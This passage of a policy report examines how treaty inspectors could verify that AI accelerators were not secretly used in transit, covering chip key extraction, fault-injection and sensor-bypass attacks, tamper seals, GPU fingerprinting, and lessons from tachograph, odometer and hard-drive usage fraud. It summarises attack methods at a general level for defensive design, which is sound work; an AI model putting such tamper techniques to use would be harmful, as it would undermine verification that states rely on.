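Neither manufacturer treats this as a fault it must fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because they are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. They describe users who now accept attestations only from processors known to be in secure buildings. This precaution would not help with a shipment, because the adversary has the chips throughout.

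Attackers can steal some keys with software alone. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processor this way. They started from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, and found that AMD had protected the secret's fuses against reading but not properly against writing. Anyone who has the root secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including versions newer than the one on the chip. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack and published a security brief about it in May 2026.

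The designer of an accelerator should therefore control who can burn its fuses as well as who can read them.

### What accelerator makers promise

No accelerator on sale appears to have documentation showing that it can resist attacks by a state that possesses it. NVIDIA does not claim this for its Hopper and Blackwell chips. These chips have a confidential-computing mode, which keeps a customer's data secret from whoever operates the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens to the connection between the host and the GPU, among the attacks this mode should withstand, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

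The list also includes data rollback and replay, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe protection only for messages between the host and the GPU, not for records that the GPU keeps while it is off, such as a usage meter's. The host and the GPU each count the messages, so they reject old ones.

None of the attacks above extracted a key from a data-centre accelerator. The memory-traffic attack would be harder to repeat on one, because an accelerator's main memory is inside the package instead of on removable modules. Tee and Happel think that someone with ion beams or laser microscopes could extract an accelerator's keys, but they base this on work with other chips. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that most if not all published physical attacks on language-model systems used conventional chips, but describes attacks on systems built from chiplets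 (smaller pieces of silicon combined in one package) as equally realistic.

A government that had broken the H100's security would want to keep this secret, so the lack of a published attack would be weak evidence that the chip is secure. A treaty's designers should assume that a determined state can extract a key from at least some accelerators, and should estimate how many it has the resources to attack.

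### One chip or three thousand

The attack on EPYC Milan had to be researched only once, because the same program can extract the secret from every chip, even though each secret is different. The Tegra attack also works on every chip of that model, but the attacker has to modify each board first. Probing with an ion beam requires new work on every chip.

Secrets that many chips share are especially dangerous. The Tegra X2's start-up code has room for 63 keys that NVIDIA can assign to device makers, one per company. Anyone who reads such a key from one chip has the key for all of that company's devices, and nobody can change it after manufacture. If a meter depended on a shared key, a state could destroy one accelerator to get it and then falsify the records of the other 2,999.

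If every chip has its own key, destroying a chip to read its key is almost pointless. The holder would have the key of a chip that can no longer compute, and would still need the keys of the chips it wanted to run.

The ten-day length of the journey gives limited protection against physical attacks. If attacking an accelerator took 45 minutes, as WireTap did, 50 technicians could attack 3,000 chips in 45 hours each. If it took a week per chip on an ion-beam machine, which is a guess, ten machines would need 29 weeks to attack the 290 H100s that could perform 10²³ FLOP in ten days. That is far longer than the journey, but the holder could steal the keys before it began.

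The average cost per chip is

A = F / n + c,

where F is the cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips, and c is the cost of applying it to each one. As an illustration, assume that developing an attack costs $10 million, that an H100 costs $25,000 to buy, and that it rents for $2 an hour.

| Attack | Chips | Average cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Software, no cost for each extra chip | 3,000 | $3,300 |
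| Software, no cost for each extra chip | 290 | $34,500 |
| Ion beam, $20,000 for each chip | 3,000 | $23,300 |

Six days of computation on one H100 would rent for $288, so at market prices none of these attacks would recover its cost on a single short journey. A year of computation while the chip was in storage would rent for about $17,500, five times the average cost per chip of the software attack on 3,000 chips. The holder could also use the same attack on later shipments without paying F again.

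Rental prices probably understate what the computation is worth to a state under a treaty, since the state cannot openly rent unmonitored chips. The purchase price of a chip is a better upper limit on what the state would pay to falsify one chip's records. If falsifying them costs more than $25,000, a holder who can smuggle undeclared accelerators would do that instead. Breaking the meter therefore only needs to cost more than the easiest alternative.

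### Making failed attacks leave a mark

A voltage sensor can detect the sudden drop that causes a fault. Raspberry Pi's chip has such sensors, and Hextree found that, at their highest sensitivity, they caught many glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible. The laser and electromagnetic attacks avoided the sensors. NVIDIA has patented a design in which circuits on one power supply detect glitches on another. Bittner and colleagues think this is promising, but warn that some glitches might cause faults without being detected.

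A light sensor near the root of trust might detect a laser, or daylight reaching the silicon after someone has opened the package. Software can help too, for example by making each important check twice. The designer should probably use several of these defenses, because each one misses some attacks.

Fault attacks usually fail many times before they succeed, and the attacker restarts the chip and tries again. The sealed-for-transfer mode would make this risky, because the holder has to use a fault to stop the chip from burning its fuse. If the fault has no effect, the chip burns the fuse and the inspectors will see the burned fuse. But if the chip crashes before the burn, the holder can try again without leaving evidence.

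Let u be the share of chips that the holder eventually gets past the seal with no burnt fuse. The chance that k chips all come through unmarked is

uᵏ.

With u = 90%, the chance is 4% for 30 chips and practically zero for 290. With u = 99%, it is 74% for 30 chips and 5% for 290. The holder can raise u by practising on spare accelerators, so this defence works better against a large secret run than a small one. Innocent failures weaken it further, because at u = 99% an attack on 290 chips would mark about three, no more than the verifier might expect from an honest shipment if one chip in a thousand fails. The inspectors would have to investigate those three instead of dismissing them as innocent failures.

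### Meshes, enclosures and keys that vanish

An active mesh is a layer of fine wires over the sensitive circuits. The chip sends signals through the wires and erases its keys if somebody cuts or diverts one. The mesh needs power to respond, so it does little to protect an unpowered chip unless there is a battery. It also normally covers only the front of the silicon, while Courdesses fired his laser at the back. The back of an accelerator's processor usually faces the cooler, so removing the cooler exposes it. A thick protective layer there would trap heat.

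A tamper-responsive enclosure applies the same idea to a whole board or server. It is a box with wires or sensors in its walls and a battery inside, and it erases a key if anyone opens or drills it. A working accelerator can give off 700 watts, which makes it hard to cool inside such a box. The chips are supposed to be off in transit, so the box could be completely closed. It could also cover the power and data connectors, so that the holder would have to break in before running anything.

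The box would generate a new key at departure and prove at arrival that it still held that key, like a chip with a random key in battery-backed memory. This would show that nobody had opened the box in a way its sensors could detect. The flood shipment would need 375 boxes if each held one server. The method could work for the H100s already in use, because the chips need no changes. But the boxes must be on site before the emergency, and someone the verifier trusts has to close them.

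The holder could still study spare boxes and learn to open them, so the wire pattern should differ from box to box. The sensors must also respond to extreme cold, because some kinds of memory keep their contents longer after the power goes off if they are cooled. More sensitive sensors would cause more false alarms.

Another defence is to avoid storing the key. The chip can derive it at each start from the pattern its memory cells settle into, which differs from chip to chip. The key disappears when the chip powers off, so an ion beam cannot find it then. Because the pattern shifts with age, the chip needs error correction to get the same key every time. An attacker can still read the key once the chip has rebuilt it. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* lists optical probing among the methods for reading both logic and memory.

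Redundant meters also help against a bypassed sensor. A meter on a separate chiplet would be harder to reach through the main processor's firmware, but it could measure only the signals its connections carry. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that a central security chiplet's limited view can let malicious chiplets bypass it. The meters should also use separate signing keys. If one key signs the seconds, the cycles and the energy total, a holder with that key can forge all three readings so that they agree.

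### Recognising a GPU without its key

If a holder may have stolen the keys, inspectors need another way to tell a real accelerator from a dummy. Tee and Happel fingerprint GPUs using the differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order over many rounds.

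The verifier chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. The seed prevents replay in the same way a nonce does.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s, close relatives of the H100, and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They identified the GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

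These are good results for a method that works on existing chips, but 24 GPUs is a very small sample. An accuracy of 98.8% would misidentify about 36 of the 3,000 chips in the flood shipment. Even with two runs, the lower end of the interval would mean 45 errors. Matching might also be harder among 3,000 chips, since some are likely to be very similar. However, the inspectors know which chip each one is supposed to be, and they can repeat the test. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so ten runs add only half a minute to the inspection allowance.

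Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport, a power cut or a change of temperature, and a shipment involves all three. A cheap test would be to fingerprint a few dozen GPUs, drive them around in a truck for a week, and fingerprint them again. Ageing may be a bigger problem for chips that are used for years between registration and inspection.

It is also unclear whether a holder could simulate the real chip well enough to produce its fingerprint on a dummy. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that the holder cannot prepare for all of them. The inspectors would still have to run the secret programs at departure to get fingerprints to compare with those taken on arrival, and they would have to use their own host so that the holder could not copy the programs.

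*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes another way to identify a physical GPU, based partly on timing measurements of its memory. The method needs no special hardware or manufacturer's key and is meant to work even on consumer graphics cards. A Chinese inspector who distrusted NVIDIA's certificates could use a method like this, or Tee and Happel's, to check American accelerators against fingerprints China had taken itself.

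## Lessons from tachographs, car odometers and disk drives

No public test has shown how well an accelerator's usage meter would resist tampering by a determined holder, but people have had reasons to falsify the usage records of other devices for decades. Lorry drivers hide driving hours, car sellers hide mileage, and fraudulent dealers hide how long disk drives have run. Regulators and manufacturers have tried making the meters harder to alter and comparing their readings with other records. Belgium almost eliminated odometer fraud in domestic sales by comparing records, without changing the odometers, but this depended on conditions that would not hold for accelerators in transit.

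### How a tachograph records driving

EU rules limit a lorry driver to nine hours of driving on most days, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A tachograph records driving and rest so that inspectors can check whether the driver kept to these limits. A driver who breaks them can deliver more loads, so the driver and the employer may both want to falsify the record. Early tachographs drew the record on paper discs, but new lorries have needed digital tachographs since 2006.

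A digital tachograph has a motion sensor on the gearbox and a recording unit in the cab. It works in four steps.

1. Pairing. A mechanic inserts a workshop card, which only approved workshops have. The sensor and the recording unit authenticate each other and agree on a secret key, so a driver cannot simply swap in another sensor.
2. Sensing. The sensor sends a pulse each time the gearbox turns by a small amount. The recording unit regularly asks for an encrypted count of the pulses and compares it with the number it received. A mismatch means that somebody may have added or removed pulses on the cable.
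3. Recording. The driver inserts a personal card, and the unit writes the driving time to the card as well as to its own memory. Anyone who altered one copy would have to alter the other too.
4. Signing. When an inspector downloads either copy, it comes with a digital signature.

Seals protect a tachograph's installation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a mechanic break a seal for repairs that affect it, but the mechanic must leave a written statement in the vehicle giving the time and the reason. An approved workshop must then check and calibrate the tachograph, and an approved party must fit a new seal within seven days. A week without a seal may be tolerable on a lorry, but in that time 3,000 H100s could perform about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the draft treaty's limit for post-training.

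The EU also requires independent security certification for the recording unit, the sensor, the cards and any external satellite receiver, according to the annex that the Government of Gibraltar publishes.

### Deceiving the sensor

Encryption protects the signal only after the sensor has produced it, so a driver can still interfere with what the sensor detects. A strong magnet stopped some older sensors from registering the gearbox's rotation. The recording unit then received a correctly encrypted count that was not rising, and it recorded a rest break while the lorry was travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. Other methods include unscrewing the sensor from the gearbox, disturbing its power supply, and fitting a device that edits or replays its signal. The European Union's definition of a periodic inspection therefore includes a search for manipulation devices.

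A usage meter has the same weak point where it connects to the accelerator's arithmetic clock.

The EU responded by adding another source of information about motion. According to Parltrack's summary of the 2014 changes, satellite positioning would replace manual entry of the lorry's location, and a radio link would let officers check remotely for signs of manipulation. If the gearbox sensor shows that a lorry stood still for an hour and the satellite receiver shows that it moved 80 kilometres, one of them must be wrong. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* (2018) describes a test procedure in which the tachograph periodically compares the two sources to detect these "motion conflicts".

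A driver could also attack the satellite receiver by jamming the signal or transmitting a false one. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists a Galileo service that authenticates navigation messages, which makes false signals harder to pass off as real.

| Generation | Main additions | Problem they address |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, from 2006 | Paired sensor, personal cards, signed records | Drivers could alter or swap paper discs |
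| Smart version 1, from 2019 | Satellite position, remote checks, new cryptography | False sensor readings, slow roadside checks |
| Smart version 2, from 2023 | Authenticated satellite messages, automatic recording of border crossings | False satellite signals, missing location entries |

The EU's Joint Research Centre prepared the security specifications for the new smart tachograph, according to Galileo GNSS's *Important milestones towards the new European Smart Tachograph*. The older system's digital certificates had no expiry date (EU Monitor), so a stolen key could remain useful indefinitely. The new specifications had to correct this oversight. But expiry dates would be awkward for accelerators in storage. A two-year certificate would lapse during three years in a warehouse, and inspectors would need an agreed way to renew it without trusting the holder.

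The 2014 regulation also tightened the rules for workshops. A mechanic with a workshop card can pair a new sensor or change the calibration, so a dishonest workshop can defeat protections that would stop a driver. The equivalent of the workshop for an accelerator is anyone who can put it into a service mode.

It is hard to tell how often roadside checks catch tachograph manipulation, because a check that finds nothing may have missed a cheating device that the driver had switched off. Tachographs are therefore better evidence of which features designers had to add because of cheating than of how well those features worked.

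### Odometer fraud before central records

Car odometers have much weaker protection. *Research for TRAN Committee* (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, found that tools for changing an odometer cost from about €150. The user plugs the tool into the car's diagnostic port and types in the desired mileage. The job takes a few minutes, and industry experts thought it had become easier since odometers went digital. Even expert technicians find the change very difficult to detect. A lower reading may earn the seller several thousand euros.

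Pastori and Vergnani collected estimates of how common the fraud was.

| Sales or cars covered | Estimate | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic sales in five EU countries | 5–12% | 2010 | Low and high scenarios in a study for Car-Pass, Belgium's mileage registry |
| Cross-border sales, same study | 30–50% | 2010 | Indicative range; the summary by Pastori and Vergnani gives 30–40% |
| Used cars in Germany | About one third | 2011 | Estimate by Munich police and an inspection association |
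| United States | 450,000 cars a year | 2002 | Estimate by the federal road-safety agency |
| United States | 190,000 cars a year | 2013 | Study by Carfax, which sells vehicle histories |

The estimates differ widely, and three of the five come from studies by or for organisations that offer a remedy. The European Parliament's *Odometer manipulation in motor vehicles* (2018) repeats the 5–12% range, but this is not independent confirmation. Pastori and Vergnani also give 3.5% as the American tampering rate. DailyDriven's *Alarming study* (2025) gives the same percentage as the chance of tampering within eleven years, so the figure should not be read as a yearly rate.

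Despite these problems, fraud is plausibly much more common in cross-border sales than in domestic ones. Pastori and Vergnani consider the main reason to be that a car's service history often doesn't follow it across the border. Wear on the car could still reveal the fraud. Inspectors who check Japanese cars bound for New Zealand look for wear that doesn't match the odometer reading and for signs that somebody has opened the instrument.

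### What Car-Pass changed

Belgium banned odometer tampering in 2000 and told garages to write each car's mileage in a paper booklet at every service. This achieved little because many older cars had no booklet, or one with only recent entries, and garages filled in the booklets by hand without a standard format.

Before 2006, the country's vehicle inspectors were already finding more than 60,000 cars a year with a lower mileage than at the previous year's inspection. This central evidence evidently did not deter sellers, probably because few buyers saw it before they paid.

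Car-Pass began operating in 2006. Garages must send it the mileage whenever they service or repair a car, and anyone selling a used car must give the buyer a certificate listing the readings and their dates. Pastori and Vergnani report Car-Pass figures showing tampering with 8.6% of Belgian-registered cars in 2006 and 0.2% two years later. In 2025, Car-Pass detected 923 cases of tampering among domestic sales, or 0.12%.

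These percentages count only cases where the odometer shows less than an earlier reading. Suppose a garage recorded 60,000 kilometres at the last service and the car has now done 75,000. The seller can set the odometer to 60,500 and the certificate will look normal. But this removes only 14,500 kilometres, which adds much less to the price than a large rollback. The frauds that Car-Pass detected in 2024 removed 99,130 kilometres on average. Frequent readings therefore make fraud less profitable even when they do not reveal it.

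The real rate is probably higher than Car-Pass's. Another company that sells vehicle histories, carVertical, puts the share of altered odometers in Belgium at 3.55%, about thirty times Car-Pass's domestic figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 86% of the cars in carVertical's data were imports and its customers may tend to check cars they already suspect.

In 2015, an estimated 17–20% of cars imported into Belgium from the Netherlands had altered odometers. The two countries began exchanging odometer readings in November 2016, so that records followed cars across the border. Over the next nine months, Belgian inspectors flagged 596 of 6,248 cars from the Netherlands, or 9.5%, counting only cars whose odometers showed at least 5,000 kilometres less than the latest Dutch reading. Car-Pass' *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed* later reported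 that fraud on these imports had fallen by 90% within a few years.

Since January 2020, Belgium has also required manufacturers to supply mileage from their own databases when somebody imports a car, according to Chini's *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium*. Car-Pass reports that the detected fraud rate for all imports fell from 2.4% in 2020 to 0.58% in 2023 and 0.50% in 2025. Foreign readings were available for only a little over half of the imports in 2025. If the rest had as much fraud, and the 0.50% is a share of all imports, the true figure would be closer to 1%. It could be higher if sellers know which cars have no foreign record.

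Under a European agreement that would extend this approach, garages and inspectors would report mileage to central databases, and manufacturers would report the mileage of connected cars every three months from first registration (newmobility.news' *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (2025)). This would close a long gap for new cars, whose first inspection could come as late as four years after registration under the rules Pastori and Vergnani describe.

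### Used disks sold as new

People who buy hard disks usually rely on SMART, a standard set of health data that includes the hours a drive has run. In January 2025, a reader of the German technology site Heise bought two Seagate drives that a dealer had described as new. Heise's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reports that their SMART data looked normal. He later used a diagnostic program to read FARM, another log that Seagate keeps on its server drives. It showed 10,000 hours of use on one drive and 15,000 on the other. He ordered replacements from a different dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that people can reset SMART data and said the FARM hours were probably correct.

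By the end of the month, at least fifty Heise readers appeared to have bought used drives sold as new, according to gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025). The number had risen to almost 200 by the time of Heise's *Hard disk fraud*, which put the drives' average use at around 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running. Heise suspected that many of the drives came from Chinese sites that had stored data for the cryptocurrency Chia and shut down when it became unprofitable.

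Seagate's *The second-hand hard drive market* (2025) advises buyers to examine the packaging and look up the drive's warranty on Seagate's website. The warranty record is stored on Seagate's computers, so nobody can change it by altering the drive. Some fraudsters got round it by giving used drives the serial numbers of newer ones. Heise's *Ironwolf also affected* describes drives with recent production dates on their labels and warranties until 2029, whose FARM logs still showed several thousand hours of use. A Seagate employee told one buyer that the drive with that serial number had first gone to somebody in the United States.

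The fraudsters later learned to change the FARM hours as well, so SMART and FARM showed the same false total. Heise's *Even more sophisticated* advised buyers to check the hours recorded for each read-write head, which the fraudsters had not changed. An old production date could also reveal that a drive was used.

The FARM log was never permanent. Heise's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks* notes that Seagate itself resets both logs when it refurbishes drives for resale. An accelerator manufacturer might want to do the same for returned chips. But if its service tools can reset the usage meter, a chip holder who obtains those tools can reset it too. A meter used to verify a treaty should therefore have no reset function.

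Investigators found one workshop after a Malaysian sales manager noticed suspiciously low prices. Seagate bought a drive, confirmed the fraud and contacted the authorities. Investigators then raided a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. Heise's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that they also found Western Digital and Toshiba drives, for which fraud is harder to prove because those drives keep no log comparable to FARM.

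### Did other records do more than tamper resistance?

Belgium provides the best evidence that they did. The fall from 8.6% to 0.2% took two years, far too little time to replace the cars on the road, and the EU did not require manufacturers to protect odometers effectively until 2017. Car-Pass made odometer changes easier to recognise without making them harder to carry out.

The records did not achieve this alone, because Belgium also ran publicity campaigns and its courts imposed stiff penalties. The Dutch figures help separate these factors a little. Dutch trade groups and motoring clubs started a voluntary mileage register in 1991, when tampering affected an estimated 13–14% of cars. The rate was still 8–9% just before 2014, when reporting became compulsory and tampering became an offence. By 2017 it was about 1%. The voluntary register had a modest effect over two decades, and the earlier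 Belgian ban, which lacked a good register, had almost none. The large improvements came when a country had both a register that covered nearly every car and penalties for contradicting it.

FARM exposed the disk drive fraud even though it was on the same device as the SMART data, but only until the fraudsters learned to change it. The warranty lookup was outside their control, but they defeated it by attaching the wrong identity to the drive. An outside register of accelerators would therefore need a stronger link to each chip than a serial number, such as a signing key that never leaves the chip or a fingerprint of its hardware.

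Tachographs show why tamper resistance is still necessary. Without encryption, a driver could edit the sensor's signal on its way to the cab, and without signatures, an employer could edit the downloaded file. Cryptography cannot prevent a magnet from stopping the gearbox sensor, so the satellite receiver provides a second measurement of the lorry's motion that works in a different way. A second sensor on the gearbox would have been less useful because the same magnet might have stopped both. Redundant meters on an accelerator should also measure different physical effects.

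One argument against giving every device the same protection is that a single successful attack could work on all of them. Some car industry experts raised this concern about a proposal to certify odometers under a common international standard. The industry opposed the proposal, partly because of the cost. The same concern applies to AI chips, because a state that defeated the protection on one chip could repeat the attack on the rest of a shipment, which may well contain 3,000 identical chips.

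### Everything happens between two readings

Car-Pass detects a rollback when the odometer shows less than the last reading that somebody else recorded. It can't detect one that stays above that reading. For a device whose true total is now M and whose last outside reading was M₀, the most that a holder can remove without contradicting the register is

M − M₀.

For a car with regular services, this might be 15,000 kilometres out of a total of 150,000, or 10%. For an accelerator, M₀ is the departure reading and all of the secret use comes after it, so the holder can remove 100% of that use. The outside record protects only the use before departure, which nobody disputes.

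A verifier needs a record made during the journey that the holder cannot roll back. Regular readings from before the journey do not help, however many there are. Regular readings work for cars because the fraud usually covers several years and the readings come much more often. Hourly reports from accelerators in long storage would have the same advantage. On a ten-day journey without contact, the verifier must rely on the chip's own tamper resistance or on a lock that prevents use.

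### A seller who owns the garages

A lorry leaves evidence in many places that its driver does not control. Suppose a tachograph shows only four hours of driving, but a delivery note shows that the lorry covered 800 kilometres that day, which would require an average speed of 200 kilometres an hour. Fuel receipts, toll records and cameras could also contradict the tachograph.

An accelerator can perform 10²³ FLOP between sites and still arrive in the same crate at the expected time. The work consumes electricity and produces heat, but in a building the verifier may not know about. The output is a file that fits on a portable drive. The verifier might become suspicious if the state later released a model that its declared chips could not have produced, but the state could keep the model secret.

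A bigger difference is that the holder may have power over other people's records. In Belgium, thousands of garages report mileage, and most have no interest in the price a particular seller gets. A state that holds the accelerators may also control the warehouse, the electricity company, the customs service and the police. Their records count as outside records only if the verifier receives them as they are made, or if somebody beyond the state's control keeps a copy.

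A fraud rate of 0.12% reflects the separate decisions of several hundred thousand sellers, most of whom were never going to cheat. With a shipment of 3,000 accelerators, one government decides whether to falsify the records, so the number of false records could be zero or all 3,000, rather than the four or so that a 0.12% rate would suggest.

Car sellers also stop cheating when it costs more than it adds to the car's price, and courts can punish those who continue. A state that wants a particular AI model may accept a much higher cost, and no court can punish it criminally, as Belgian courts punish dealers. Any consequences would have to come from the other parties to the agreement.

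Finally, an overlooked log like FARM is an unreliable basis for a treaty. An American inspector might catch a rollback using an undocumented record on an NVIDIA chip that the Chinese holder didn't know about. If the roles were reversed, the holder might know about the record and the inspector might not. Once either side used such a log to make an accusation, it would have to explain the evidence, and the next holder would know what to change.

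## A transfer worked through from departure to arrival

Outside records cover the time before a journey but not the journey itself, so inspectors would have to combine several checks on the chips at departure and arrival. Suppose a state moves 10,000 accelerators, in 1,250 servers, from one data centre to another. It has given the 14 days' notice that MIRI's draft treaty requires, and inspectors from the rival state can work at both sites. But nobody escorts the trucks, and the inspectors cannot see the crates for ten days.

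### Chips on sale in 2026

An accelerator bought in 2026 can sign a report of its identity and firmware. It has no operating licence that could be cancelled, and the holder can probably rewrite the chip's record of use. The departure could go as follows.

1. The inspectors compare the packing list with the register of chips, which Scher and colleagues would have each state update at least every 90 days.
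2. They connect the accelerators to host servers they have brought themselves. Each chip signs a nonce together with its identity and firmware measurements, then runs a fingerprinting program.
3. They note how long each chip has had its driver loaded and how many memory errors it has recorded. The TPM in each original server creates a new key and signs its clock and reset count.
4. They cut the power, photograph the boards, and put numbered seals on the servers.

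At the destination, inspectors meet the trucks at the gate, and nobody else applies power until they have finished. They examine the seals and boards, then repeat the readings in the same order. If the holder's technicians started the servers before the inspection, even to check for damage, they would raise the same counts as a secret run.

The inspectors should also check who is showing them round. Avellar and Grunewald report that in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. They recommend comparing company representatives' credentials with a list submitted in advance, and testing that the equipment works.

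If moving eight accelerators into a test host and back takes an hour (a guess), 25 technicians would need 50 hours at each site. To save time, the inspectors could use their own hosts for only a random sample and test the rest in the original servers, but a modified server might interfere with those readings.

These checks would probably catch dummies and unapproved firmware, but not a holder who opened the servers, ran the accelerators in borrowed hosts, rewrote the usage records, and replaced the seals convincingly. The evidence that these chips were not operated therefore comes mainly from the seals, or from tamper-responsive boxes if the inspectors have them. A firmware licence of the kind Petrie designed would add a lock without new hardware, but he accepts that physical attacks could defeat it.

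### Chips designed for the purpose

Now suppose each of the same 10,000 chips must request a licence at every start and has a usage meter in protected memory, spare fuses, and unworn ring oscillators. Nobody appears to sell such a chip yet. The departure would have more steps, but most could be automatic.

1. The licensing authority puts all 10,000 identities on a transfer list. The chips run the fingerprinting program, and the authority then stops answering their requests.
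2. Each chip signs a nonce with its identity, usage total, fuse count, firmware version, and the oldest firmware it will accept.
3. The inspectors restart each chip and try to run a short job, which it should refuse. On a few dozen chips, they also try an old licence, old firmware and the factory test modes.
4. They measure a fresh oscillator and send the sealed-for-transfer command. The chip burns a fuse, connects the oscillator to the supply of the arithmetic units, and creates a random key in battery-backed memory.
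5. They watch the power go off and seal the crates.

The order of the tests matters more on arrival, because some tests spoil others. The inspectors measure the oscillator first, because the other tests would wear it. Next, the chip reports the fuse count from start-up and signs a nonce with the random key, which it would lose if it did any work. The inspectors then read the usage total and firmware versions, and confirm that the chip still will not run a job.

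The authority issues a licence lasting a few minutes only after that. The inspectors run a known workload to check whether any of the meters' sensors have been bypassed. They repeat the fingerprint last because it needs a working chip.

The authority could release each chip as it passes or hold the whole shipment until the inspectors have finished. Releasing chips early might let the holder put evidence back into use before anyone has examined it. But holding 10,000 H100s for three days would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip, so the agreement should set a deadline.

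| Check | False claim it would catch | Chips on sale in 2026 | Purpose-built chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and fingerprint | These are the chips that left | Yes, though nobody has tested fingerprints after transport | Yes |
| Firmware version and minimum | Only approved firmware could have run | Partly | Yes, unless the maker signed a special version |
| Host's TPM counts | The original servers stayed off | Yes | Yes, but the chips may have run elsewhere |
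| Usage total | The chips did no work | Weakly | Yes, unless somebody bypassed the sensor |
| Fuse count and random key | Nobody switched the chips on | No | Yes, unless a fault stopped the chip from recording it |
| Refusal to run a job | The licence lock is still in place | No | Yes, but not that it held throughout |
| Fresh oscillator | The silicon did not age | No | Yes, after roughly a day of use |
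| Tamper-responsive box | Nobody reached the chips | Yes, with added boxes | Yes, with added boxes |
| Examination of the board and package | Nobody altered the hardware | Yes, on the chips examined | Yes, on the chips examined |

### How many chips to examine closely

Inspectors can take electronic readings from every chip. To examine a chip closely, they would remove the cooler, look for tool marks and hidden devices, and read the fuses with an independent power supply. This might take hours per chip, so they would have to examine only a sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes sample inspections at data centres and storage sites, in which inspectors name randomly chosen chips by their unique identifiers and the operator must produce them.

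Suppose the holder used a fraction f of the chips, and an examination of a used chip reveals the use with probability q. The chance that m random examinations catch at least one is

1 − (1 − qf)ᵐ.

With 50 examinations that never miss a used chip (q = 1), the chance of detecting at least one is 99.5% if the holder used 10% of the chips, but only 39% if the holder used 1%. If the examinations miss half of the used chips (q = 0.5), the chance when the holder used 10% falls to 92%.

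The formula treats each draw as independent, although inspectors would not examine the same chip twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact version for q = 1. If k of n chips are bad, the chance of selecting at least one is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m chips from n. For 50 chips out of 10,000, the two formulas differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point when 1% are bad. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which is about finding nuclear warheads hidden on satellites, uses the same calculation and describes it as the basis of many verification regimes, including nuclear safeguards.

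The value of f depends on how much computation the holder wants. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) derives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in a forbidden training run. If the run needs H FLOP, each chip performs a FLOP per day, and the holder has T days and C chips, then

f = H / (a × T × C).

This assumes the holder uses as few chips as possible. For 10²³ FLOP in ten days on H100s, f is about 2.9%, or 290 chips. The table shows how many of the 10,000 chips inspectors would have to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one used chip, if every used chip they examine is identified as used. The figures assume 40% utilisation for the full ten days, with 16-bit work on the H100s and 8-bit work on the Rubins.

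| Target (FLOP) | H100s used | Sample needed | Rubins used | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30 | 950 | 2 | 7,800 |
| 10²³ | 290 | 100 | 17 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁴ | 2,900 | 9 | 170 | 170 |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that nobody needs to audit every chip, because a leading training run takes so many that random audits would probably find evidence of diversion. This is right for the bottom row of the table, but doubtful for post-training on new chips and wrong for two Rubins. Long storage also weakens the argument, because eight H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those eight, inspectors would have to examine about 3,100 of the 10,000 chips.

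The probability q is also ambiguous. If an examination catches half of all used chips because tool marks are faint on some of them, examining more chips raises the chance of detection. But q = 0.5 could instead mean an even chance that the inspectors' method works at all against this holder's attack. The chance of detection then can't exceed 50%, even if they examine all 10,000 chips. Inspectors should therefore use several kinds of examination rather than one kind on a very large sample.

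The holder must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, and must not suspect the inspectors of choosing chips for the commercial secrets they hold. Each side could pick a secret random number and publish its hash once the crates are under observation. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would determine the sample. Neither side could change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match. If the holder refused to reveal its number or produce a selected chip, the inspectors should count that as a failed test.

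### Dead chips, flat batteries and lost logs

An honest shipment of 10,000 chips will almost certainly contain some that fail a test. If one chip in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, the inspectors should expect ten false alarms, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Six independent checks, each with that error rate, would raise the expected number to about 60.

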